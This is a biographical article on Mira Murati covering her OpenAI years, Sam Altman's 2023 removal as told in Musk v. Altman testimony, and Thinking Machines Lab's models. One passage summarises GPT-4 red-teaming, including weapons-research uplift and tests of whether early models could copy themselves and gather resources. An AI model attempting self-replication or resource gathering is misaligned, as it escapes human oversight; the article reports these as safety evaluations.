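# Mira Murati: chief technology officer and interim chief executive of OpenAI, and founder of Thinking Machines Lab

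## Murati's work at OpenAI, 2018 to autumn 2023

Mira Murati is an Albanian-American engineer and technology executive. She was chief technology officer of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, from May 2022 until she resigned in September 2024. She was also its interim chief executive for about two days in November 2023, after the board removed Sam Altman. After leaving OpenAI, she founded Thinking Machines Lab, which in July 2026 released its first open-weights model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Much of what outsiders know about her years at OpenAI comes from Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. The evidence included internal documents and Murati's recorded deposition, in which lawyers questioned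 her under oath before the trial.

*Meet Mira Murati, the 36-year-old tech prodigy who shot to fame* (Smith, 2025) reports that Murati studied mathematics at Colby College and mechanical engineering at Dartmouth, finishing in 2012. After a short aerospace job, she joined Tesla in 2013 as a senior product manager on the Model X. In 2016 she moved to Leap Motion, an augmented-reality startup, as vice president of product and engineering. None of these jobs was in machine-learning research.

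### OpenAI and its nonprofit board

OpenAI was two and a half years old when Murati arrived, and it had almost nothing to sell. Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, had launched it as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, became OpenAI's chief scientist. Their stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's tax return for 2017 lists 99 employees and about $33 million in revenue, most of it donations. It also mentions a program that beat top human players at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2.

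Musk left the board in February 2018, four months before Murati joined. OpenAI (2025), in a court filing against him, attributed his departure to the other founders' refusal to give him control or to merge the organisation into Tesla. This is one litigant's account, but emails from the time support the part about control. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk in September 2017 that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same message, reproduced in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations and that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

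The founders settled on a profit-seeking company underneath the nonprofit. Altman circulated the terms in August 2018, and OpenAI announced the structure in March 2019, calling it "capped-profit" because it limited what investors could earn. Under the unusual terms, investors were to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", the company had no obligation to make a profit, and the nonprofit's directors owed their legal duties to the nonprofit alone. Those directors could dismiss the chief executive of the whole enterprise.

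In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With three of the six votes, the independent directors could remove Altman only if Brockman or Sutskever joined them.

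OpenAI's money came from Microsoft, which had no seat on the board. Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019 and more than $12 billion in later rounds, by GeekWire's count. Altman told Musk in an October 2020 text that OpenAI could not compete with Google's DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft offered them with the least compromise. The directors owed nothing to investors, even though OpenAI could not do its work without their money. Murati spent much of her time at OpenAI on the commercial side of this arrangement.

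### From vice president to chief technology officer

Murati joined OpenAI in June 2018 as vice president of applied AI and partnerships, where "applied" meant turning research into products customers could use. She told Fortune that she came because of AGI, in an interview quoted in *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* (Brice, 2024). She was not sure AGI would happen, but thought that even getting close would give people technologies more important than any they had made before.

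Murati said in the deposition that nobody had expected OpenAI's GPT models, which generate text, to be commercial when the company developed them, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. But in 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model, and licensed a copy to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Murati became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships the same year, and according to a 2023 profile in Fortune, she helped oversee the Microsoft partnership.

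OpenAI promoted Murati to chief technology officer on 5 May 2022. In *OpenAI leadership team update*, Altman (2022) wrote that she had led the research, product and partnership functions for the previous 18 months, and that the new title reflected this. He also made Brockman president and said he was "currently focused on training our flagship AI systems".

### Managing the releases and doing the research

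Altman's announcement is also the best guide to what Murati did on DALL·E, OpenAI's system for generating pictures from written descriptions. He called her "instrumental" in bringing research, product and partnerships together for its release. This credits her with coordination, but he does not say that she designed or trained the model.

Accounts of Murati's role in ChatGPT are less precise. Fortune's *Mira Murati*, a short entry in a ranking, calls her "the driving force" behind it, and Time's *Mira Murati* credits her with helping to build it. Interviews from the period are more careful. Lev-Ram and Abrams (2023), in *Meet the 34-year-old CTO behind OpenAI's ChatGPT*, say she "oversees" ChatGPT, which is probably accurate. Fast Company's *How OpenAI CTO Mira Murati became one of tech's most influential innovators* opens with six people at a weekly meeting of ChatGPT's leadership team in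 January 2023.

Other people led the research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team that trained ChatGPT, and Jakub Pachocki led the development of GPT-4, the more capable model that followed. Sutskever was chief scientist throughout. The phrase "driving force" leaves out all three, as well as Brockman, whose work on the flagship systems Altman had singled out six months before ChatGPT appeared.

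Murati still had a substantial role. When OpenAI's board named her interim chief executive in November 2023, it described her as already leading the company's research, product and safety functions (OpenAI, 2023). Those functions cover most of the work on a model from its first training run to its public release. In her 2024 farewell note, Murati wrote that Altman and Brockman had trusted her "to lead the technical organization". It is fair to describe her as the executive responsible for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, with other people doing the science.

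### How OpenAI released its models

Murati's job as the executive in charge included deciding who got access to a model and when. OpenAI kept its strongest models on its own and Microsoft's computers and let people use them as a service, without releasing the weights. A company that does this can monitor how people use a model, change it, cut off a user, or release it to a small group first. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a limited group of users in April 2022 and kept a waiting list until that September.

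GPT-4 had the longest preparation. In the system card, a public report on the model's behaviour and risks, OpenAI wrote that it had been working on the model and its deployment plan since early August 2022. The public got GPT-4 in March 2023. In between, outside specialists tried to make it do harmful things, a practice known as red-teaming. OpenAI (2023) summarised their findings in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit:

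- On chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, though OpenAI judged that access to the model was not enough by itself to let anyone build a weapon.
- On hacking, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was good at drafting deceptive messages if the tester supplied background on the target. OpenAI then trained it further to refuse malicious requests of this kind.
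- The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it.

Microsoft followed the same pattern with Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran on GPT-4. In its statement for the summit, Microsoft (2023) described a limited preview before the broader release and a cap on exchanges per session to keep conversations from drifting.

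ChatGPT was the exception, because OpenAI opened it to everyone on the first day, in November 2022. The company did not tell the nonprofit board beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in an interview that Fortune (2024) reported. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time and a close associate of Musk's, testified in 2026 that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about this. Both women blamed Altman, but Murati ran the product side, and the board's complaint is at least partly about how the whole management team worked.

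### The deployment safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a deployment safety board (DSB), separate from OpenAI's nonprofit board, to judge whether models were safe to release. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021, well before any law required such reviews. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed the DSB's approval before either company could deploy it. For each review, staff at both companies documented what risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The DSB had no say over whether to train a model.

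According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that the process had covered "several frontier models, including GPT-4", but did not name the others. OpenAI's statement did not name the DSB's members. Murati led the safety function, so the people who prepared OpenAI's files presumably worked under her, but that does not establish that she had a vote on the DSB.

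How well did it work? The companies' own descriptions make it sound orderly. Testimony and later reporting are less flattering:

- Microsoft released GPT-4 to users in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had finished its evaluation, an episode that TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman.
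- In winter 2022 Altman told the nonprofit board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts.

Toner's own verdict, in her deposition, was that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She added that making AI models is closer to alchemy than to chemistry, so nobody has a clear-cut test for safety. That seems a reasonable defence of the people doing the reviews. It does not cover the India release or the two missing approvals, where the trouble was that people went around the process or misreported its results. (Murati's testimony about another model, which she said Altman had wrongly told her could skip review, concerns the same weakness.)

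### The document of 30 September 2022

Murati set out her own complaints about how Altman ran things in a document dated 30 September 2022, when she had been chief technology officer for not quite five months. At the time, her staff were preparing GPT-4, ChatGPT was two months from release, and OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft for more money. The document became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. The fullest account of it is Field's article in The Verge, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Field writes that Murati apparently shared the document with Altman directly.

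Her main complaint was that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was producing "chaos and churn". She wrote that executives talked about focus but tried to do everything fast, because of repeated pressure to change priorities and move people between projects. She also thought that Altman and the other executives disagreed about the importance of the applied AI team, whose work OpenAI had hired her to run.

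She also objected to hearing Altman's concerns about her area from other people, which she said undermined the company's leadership and wasted the chance to fix the problem. When he did speak to her, he tended to say both that some team or person was failing and that he didn't know what was going on and so might be wrong. That would be maddening, because a manager can't act on the criticism without ignoring the caveat.

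Murati also wrote that "doing what the users want is not in the DNA of OpenAI". The goal people cited most was $100 million in revenue, and she described Altman's position as "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She seems to be objecting, as a product executive, to having a sales target without an agreed idea of what customers should get for their money, more than to commercialism at a nonprofit.

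Murati asked Altman to "get informed" before reaching a judgement and to propose changes through official channels. If he was unsure how something was going, she wanted him to come straight to her and set up in-depth reviews until he felt he understood it. She also asked him to raise his concerns about her with her directly.

The document has a great advantage as evidence over everything said in court, because Murati wrote it more than a year before Altman's removal, when she had no lawsuit to think about and no part in a boardroom fight to explain. But it gives only her side. Field reports no reply from Altman, and the article includes only selected passages.

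In the deposition Murati stood by what she had written and called her concerns "completely management related". She said she had wanted Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her ability to do her job. Her complaint in September 2022 was that he was badly informed and hard to work for, and the passages Field quotes from the document don't mention safety or accuse him of lying. The accusation of dishonesty came later. Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported her testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had at times deceived her. By autumn 2023 Sutskever was collecting material from her for a memo to the independent directors.

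## Altman's removal and Murati's part in it, November 2023

Much of the written evidence against Altman reached the independent directors in a 52-page memo from Sutskever, and much of its content came from Murati. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been talking to the independent directors about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He got "most or all" of the ones he used from Murati. Keach Hagey had reported as much in The Wall Street Journal that March, and Sutskever confirmed it under oath.

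On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussion.

When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how much of this he had checked, his answers showed that he had checked very little. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and it hadn't occurred to him to ask Brockman, who sat on the board with him.

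This makes the memo weaker evidence than its length suggests. Directors who heard similar complaints from the chief scientist and the chief technology officer could easily have thought they had two independent witnesses when, on several points, they had one. Murati's information could still have been true, and Sutskever also had years of his own dealings with Altman to draw on. He told Eddy that he had "fully believed" Murati, and that he now treats second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. He thought he had probably shown Murati the finished memo but did not definitely remember doing so.

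### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Sutskever gave one part of the memo the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. The dispute was over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, had to go through the deployment safety board (DSB) before release.

Murati gave her account in a deposition, which Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model didn't need the review. She checked with Kwon and confirmed that his version and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review anyway. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth, she said "No".

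Sutskever, who brought the accusation to the directors, knew much less. He hadn't spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had once thought he knew whether Altman wanted it reviewed, but later realised he didn't.

By Murati's account, the model got its safety review because she had checked. It is harder to establish whether Altman lied. Murati knew at first hand only that he and Kwon had told her different things, which she called "misalignment". Altman might have misheard Kwon, or overstated a vague remark as a clearance. But a chief executive who tells the head of the safety function that the lawyers have waived a safety review ought to be sure that they have, and carelessness about that would be nearly as bad as lying.

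### From the vote to Altman's return

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive. Altman and Brockman, the other two directors, had no part in it. Brockman wrote on X the next day that Murati had found out on Thursday night, before the rest of the management team.

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when he joined a video call on Friday 17 November. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. Altman asked whether he could help with anything. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed about 260 people, as retold by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

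The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. That omission was probably their worst mistake, because everyone who had to decide whether to back them had to guess their reasons. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a more specific explanation, and he called the board's handling "amateur city", GeekWire reported. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said in his deposition that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced.

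Murati, now OpenAI's interim chief executive, wanted Altman back, as did most of its staff. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her texts to Altman show that she also used her new position to rehire him, but the directors plainly did not accept this.

At one meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Toner's legal duty was to the nonprofit, so if she thought the company had become a danger to the nonprofit's purpose, whether it should survive was an open question. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which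 she would be right, but he was sure that OpenAI was not in them.

Meanwhile, Microsoft was trying to work out what had happened. On the morning of Sunday 19 November, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues an explanation. It began with Sutskever, who Scott wrote had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the explanation.

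Over 14 hours between Sunday and Monday, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages, which Field describes in detail. Altman wanted to know whether things looked "directionally good or bad", because Nadella and others were anxious. Murati told him they looked very bad. The exchange inspired countless memes when it came out at the trial, as Fortune (2026) noted. The rest of it is more informative:

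- The directors had taken Murati through their reasons for thinking that Altman couldn't be chief executive, and they wanted a replacement other than her in place that night. She called their choice "rando twitch guy". This was Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.
- Altman offered to walk away if that would help. He also asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back.
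- He asked whether to send the directors the employees' letter. Murati thought it wouldn't matter, because they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want Altman in control of AGI.
- She hoped that Nadella could "help undo this".

She was also writing to Nadella, and most of the messages in the thread were hers. In one she told him that she was not putting her name on something, apparently the directors' Sunday statement standing by their decision. On Monday morning she asked him to publicly support the whole OpenAI team so that it wouldn't lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Musk's lawyers and OpenAI's lawyers each offered the thread as an exhibit.

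By then Shear had replaced Murati as interim chief executive, and Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman. Murati had been in charge for about two days, which *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) called a "blink-and-you-missed-it" affair.

The staff letter went public on Monday 20 November. The signatories demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return, and threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft otherwise. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. Early that morning Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and gave Sutskever's signature as the reason.

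On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. By evening he was proposing a settlement in which he would return as chief executive without a board seat, and the board would consist of Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. He was back by 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and Murati became chief technology officer again.

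### Murati's account and Toner's

Murati maintains that she had serious complaints about how Altman managed people, but that none of them justified firing him. When a lawyer asked in her deposition whether, by autumn 2023, she had found Altman candid with her, she answered, "Not always" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. But she had wanted him to stay, and she faulted the directors for a process that people couldn't trust. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

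Murati recalled Altman "creating chaos" among the executives, according to Khaleej Times. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* says she was describing Musk, but this must be a mistake. Musk had left OpenAI's board before she arrived, and she had already used the word "chaos" to describe Altman's management in a document she wrote in September 2022.

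At a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco in June 2026, Murati said that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she hadn't acted quickly. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) called it her first appearance in 18 months. She said that, however messy it looked from outside, she had known at each point that she needed to provide continuity and get the team back to work. A Chinese report of the event, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), presents her account alongside a very different description by Toner.

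In her deposition, Toner agreed that Sutskever had started the process by coming to her with his concerns, and said that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, led to Altman's dismissal. She also said that what Murati and Sutskever brought to the directors had materially added to their own concerns, and that Murati's conversations with them were a significant factor in the decision. After the dismissal, Toner found Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could legitimise what they had done. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati was the person best placed to legitimise the decision, by telling her staff what she had told the directors.

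The texts count against Toner's description of Murati as passive, at least after the first day or so. By Sunday Murati had rehired Altman, was lobbying Nadella and was refusing to sign the directors' statement. The description may fit the earlier period, when she had accepted the appointment and the staff had not yet made it obvious which side would win. Toner also has a reason to stress Murati's failure to speak up, since the alternative is to blame the board for its own defeat.

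Murati's description of her motives as "completely management related" suits the complaints of September 2022, but it's an odd description of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, which concerned a safety review. Fortune (2025) also cites an article by Hao in The Atlantic, in which Murati tells staff in 2023 that she isn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. She wouldn't have put it that way if she had only wanted clearer instructions from her boss. Perhaps she saw bad management at an AGI company as a danger in itself, in which case the distinction she drew for the lawyers is too sharp.

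Murati had given her staff a narrower account in March 2024, after The New York Times reported that she had raised concerns about Altman with the board. She said that she had never gone to the directors to criticise him, and that individual directors had approached her and she had told them only things Altman already knew. Sutskever's testimony is partly consistent with this, since the directors asked him for screenshots and he then got them from her. Her evidence was still important even if the directors asked first, and her message to staff gave no indication that most of the memo's screenshots had come from her.

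The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings the same month. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. This is fairly close to Murati's position. The summary was short, and OpenAI released no full report. Robertson and colleagues reported that Zilis, the former director, testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened worried her more than anything else in the affair.

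### Supplying the evidence and opposing the dismissal

Field thinks that Murati's documents mostly confuse her own story, but they do so only if the story has to be about loyalty, with Murati first against Altman and then for him. A person can believe both that her boss deceives her and that firing him overnight, with no explanation, will wreck the company. Many others at OpenAI seem to have held similar views. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, told the jury that she signed the staff letter because she was afraid everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. Sutskever signed it three days after telling Altman that he was fired. Murati didn't change her mind about Altman once he was back. She testified that he still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

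Her conduct towards her colleagues is harder to defend. She pressed the directors for a better justification, though she had supplied some of their best material. In the texts Field quotes, she passes on to Altman "all the reasons and the issues with you" as the directors' view, without mentioning that she had supplied any of them. She then put her name at the top of a letter that attacked the directors' process and complained that they had replaced her "against the best interests of the company", although by Toner's account she had been reluctant to do the job on their terms. She could have told the staff that she had criticised Altman to the board and still thought the dismissal a mistake. That would have been uncomfortable that weekend, when Altman might soon have been her boss again, but it was true and would have helped them judge the dismissal.

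The argument that she had to save OpenAI from collapse is also somewhat circular. The company was close to collapse partly because its staff were threatening to leave, and she was the first to sign the letter threatening this. But the danger was real even without her signature, because Microsoft had offered to hire them all and OpenAI couldn't train its models without Microsoft's money.

The dismissal would have had a much better chance of holding if Murati had publicly backed it on the Friday, because the staff would have heard specific complaints from an executive they worked for. But Nadella would still have wanted Altman, and the directors would still have had to find someone whom both Nadella and the researchers would accept. Toner is right that Murati had more influence than she used, but using it may not have been enough to keep Altman out.

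### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman has never said much about the specifics. When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the board. The doubts kept resurfacing, including in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who later co-founded Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz described the memos' contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

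At the trial a month later, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who spoke of concerns about his truthfulness. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy, according to the German broadcaster DW. When questioned about his trustworthiness, Altman said, among other things, "I have heard people say that."

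The jury decided against Musk in May 2026 and the judge upheld the decision, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class in what not to put*. OpenAI argued, among other things, that he had sued too late, and its lawyers put in evidence a February 2023 tweet in which he was already calling it a "maximum-profit company". The jury could reject his suit over OpenAI's charitable purpose without deciding whether Altman had misled Murati about GPT-4 Turbo or whether the directors had been right to fire Altman, so the verdict barely affects the credibility of her testimony. She testified under oath and was specific about GPT-4 Turbo, but she did so as the head of a company that competes with Altman's.

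## Departure from OpenAI and the building of Thinking Machines Lab, 2024 to 2026

Murati stayed at OpenAI for ten months after Altman's return. Her most visible job in that time was introducing GPT-4o in a livestream on 13 May 2024. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature had used one model to turn speech into text, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud, so the second model never received the speaker's tone. GPT-4o handled text, images and sound in a single model, and it answered quickly enough for something like normal conversation. Murati's own company later worked on the same problem.

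Many of her colleagues left during those months. Sutskever left, as did Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on long-term AI safety. Schulman moved to Anthropic in August, and Brockman took a leave of absence. Brice adds that nearly half of a key safety team had left by September.

### The resignation

On 25 September 2024 Murati announced on X that she was leaving to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". She didn't say where she was going or when she would finish. Later that day Altman announced that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, were leaving too. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* quotes his post, which said the three had "made these decisions independently of each other and amicably". OpenAI and Murati's representative declined to add anything.

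The departures came at a bad time for OpenAI, which was trying to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of about $150 billion. Altman had also recently told staff that its nonprofit structure would change. A joint walkout would worry investors more than three separate decisions to leave, so Altman had a reason to stress that the decisions were separate, though that doesn't make his statement false.

Murati's reasons for leaving are only partly known. She testified later that Altman's habits had not improved after his return, and Brice mentions a report that she had raised concerns with the board about "a race to the bottom on safety". Either could have led her to leave. Her farewell note thanked Altman and Brockman for their trust and support and called OpenAI's latest releases the start of a new era, but people often write such things when they leave, whatever they think of their boss.

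Her stated reason for leaving is fairly plausible, since within five months she had a company with about 30 employees. Zoph was its chief technology officer, which makes it a little harder to believe that he left "independently", though he could have decided to leave OpenAI before he decided to join her.

### Founding, first money and control

Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She was chief executive, and Schulman, who had left Anthropic after about six months, was chief scientist. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz as the other co-founders, and says the early team also included people from Meta and the French company Mistral.

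In its founding post, the company said it would build "multimodal systems that work with people collaboratively", instead of concentrating only on fully autonomous ones. (Multimodal systems handle several kinds of input, such as text, sound and images.) It complained that the top labs kept knowledge of how to train advanced models to themselves, and that people found the models hard to adapt to their own needs. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* contrasts this approach with those of Anthropic and Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, which it describes as more single-minded about building AI more powerful than humans. The post did not name a product or a date.

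In June 2025 Thinking Machines Lab raised almost $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). Most reports quote $12 billion, which includes the new money. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) calls the round a record for a seed round, a startup's first substantial fundraising. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led it, and the other investors included Nvidia, AMD and the government of Albania, where Murati was born.

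Murati also kept unusual control of the company. Her board votes outweigh those of all the other directors combined, according to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) likewise says she can decide major corporate questions whatever the other directors do. If those questions include who is chief executive, the other directors can't fire her as OpenAI's board fired Altman. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, but Murati's voting rights leave that decision largely to her.

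### Tinker

Tinker, the company's first product, came out in October 2025 and opened to everyone that December. It is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to suit a particular use. For most customers, the alternative is to write a careful prompt for a general-purpose chatbot, but the model may not follow it reliably. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but for a large model it requires a cluster of specialised processors and people who know how to run one.

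Tinker splits this work between the customer and the company. Customers supply the data and write their own training loops, and Tinker carries out the computation on remote machines, as the research firm Sacra describes it. A training loop is the program that repeats the basic cycle of training:

1. Give the model a batch of examples.
2. Measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the gap, then start again with a new batch.

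The customer writes the training loop, which sets what the model learns from, what counts as a good answer and when to stop training. The customer also picks the starting model, which can come from another developer. Thinking Machines Lab runs the hardware and charges for its use.

The company later demonstrated this by asking its own model, Inkling, to train itself never to use the letter "e", which prompting can't reliably achieve. Inkling wrote a plan, generated the training data and a test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. This was a toy example, but it suggests that a customer who can say clearly what a model should do may not need to write much of the training code.

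### Interaction models

At the Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati previewed what Thinking Machines Lab calls interaction models. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) contrasts them with the usual exchange of prompts and answers.

An ordinary chatbot waits until the user has finished, processes the whole message and then replies, and it normally takes in nothing new while replying. Voice assistants mostly do the same, with an extra component that estimates when the speaker has stopped. This works for questions but is clumsy for anything two people would do together, such as fixing a bicycle or talking through a drawing, where they interrupt each other and respond to what they see.

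An interaction model processes audio, video and text as they arrive and can respond while still receiving input. In principle, it could point out a mistake as the user makes it, or stop mid-explanation because the user looks confused. Of everything the company has shown, the interaction model follows most directly from its founding aim of building systems that work with people, but it is also the least tested. The company still described it as a preview when it launched Inkling a month later.

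### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch, on 15 July 2026 and published the full weights. The model accepts text, images and audio. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens, which are words, word fragments, or their equivalents in images, audio and video.

Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 41 billion of them, about 4%, for any one token. Many of its layers contain a large set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Producing a token therefore takes roughly as much calculation as it would in a 41-billion-parameter model, while training can spread what the model learns over all 975 billion.

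Using only some experts for each token reduces calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. At two bytes per parameter, Inkling's weights take up almost two terabytes. Anyone can download the model, but very few people own a machine that can run it. Many people who want to adapt Inkling will have to rent computers, which the company rents out through Tinker. This helps explain how it can give away its main model and still expect to make money.

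Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the post that announced the model, says Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The post recommends it as a base for customisation because the model handles several kinds of input, lets users control how much it reasons before answering and is available on Tinker.

The most useful result in the post comes from Design Arena, where people compare two web apps without knowing which models built them. Inkling scored 1257, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Among open-weights models, it ranked between the Chinese GLM 5.2, at 1275, and Kimi K2.6, at 1249. Claude Sonnet 5 led with 1333. If these scores work like chess ratings, as scores on such leaderboards usually do, people would prefer Sonnet 5's app to Inkling's about 61% of the time and would be almost evenly split between Inkling's and GLM 5.2's. This is a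 good result for a first model, but it covers only one skill, and the company chose which leaderboard to feature.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small on 30 July, with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. According to the company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the model performed about as well as Inkling at roughly a quarter of the size. Many users therefore had much less reason to choose Inkling, only 15 days after its release.

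### Inkling 2 and the competition

The second generation began on 5 November 2026 with Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. At first the company offered the model only through Tinker and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares the model with open-weights rivals on six tests of coding and automated AI research. All scores are percentages, and a dash means the company gave no score.

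| Test | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode v2.0 | 25.4 | 28.5 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 7.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 68.5 | 63.4 | 60.0 |
| SWEBench Pro v2 (Hard) | 86.3 | – | 88.2 | – | 82.4 |
| Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | 81.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
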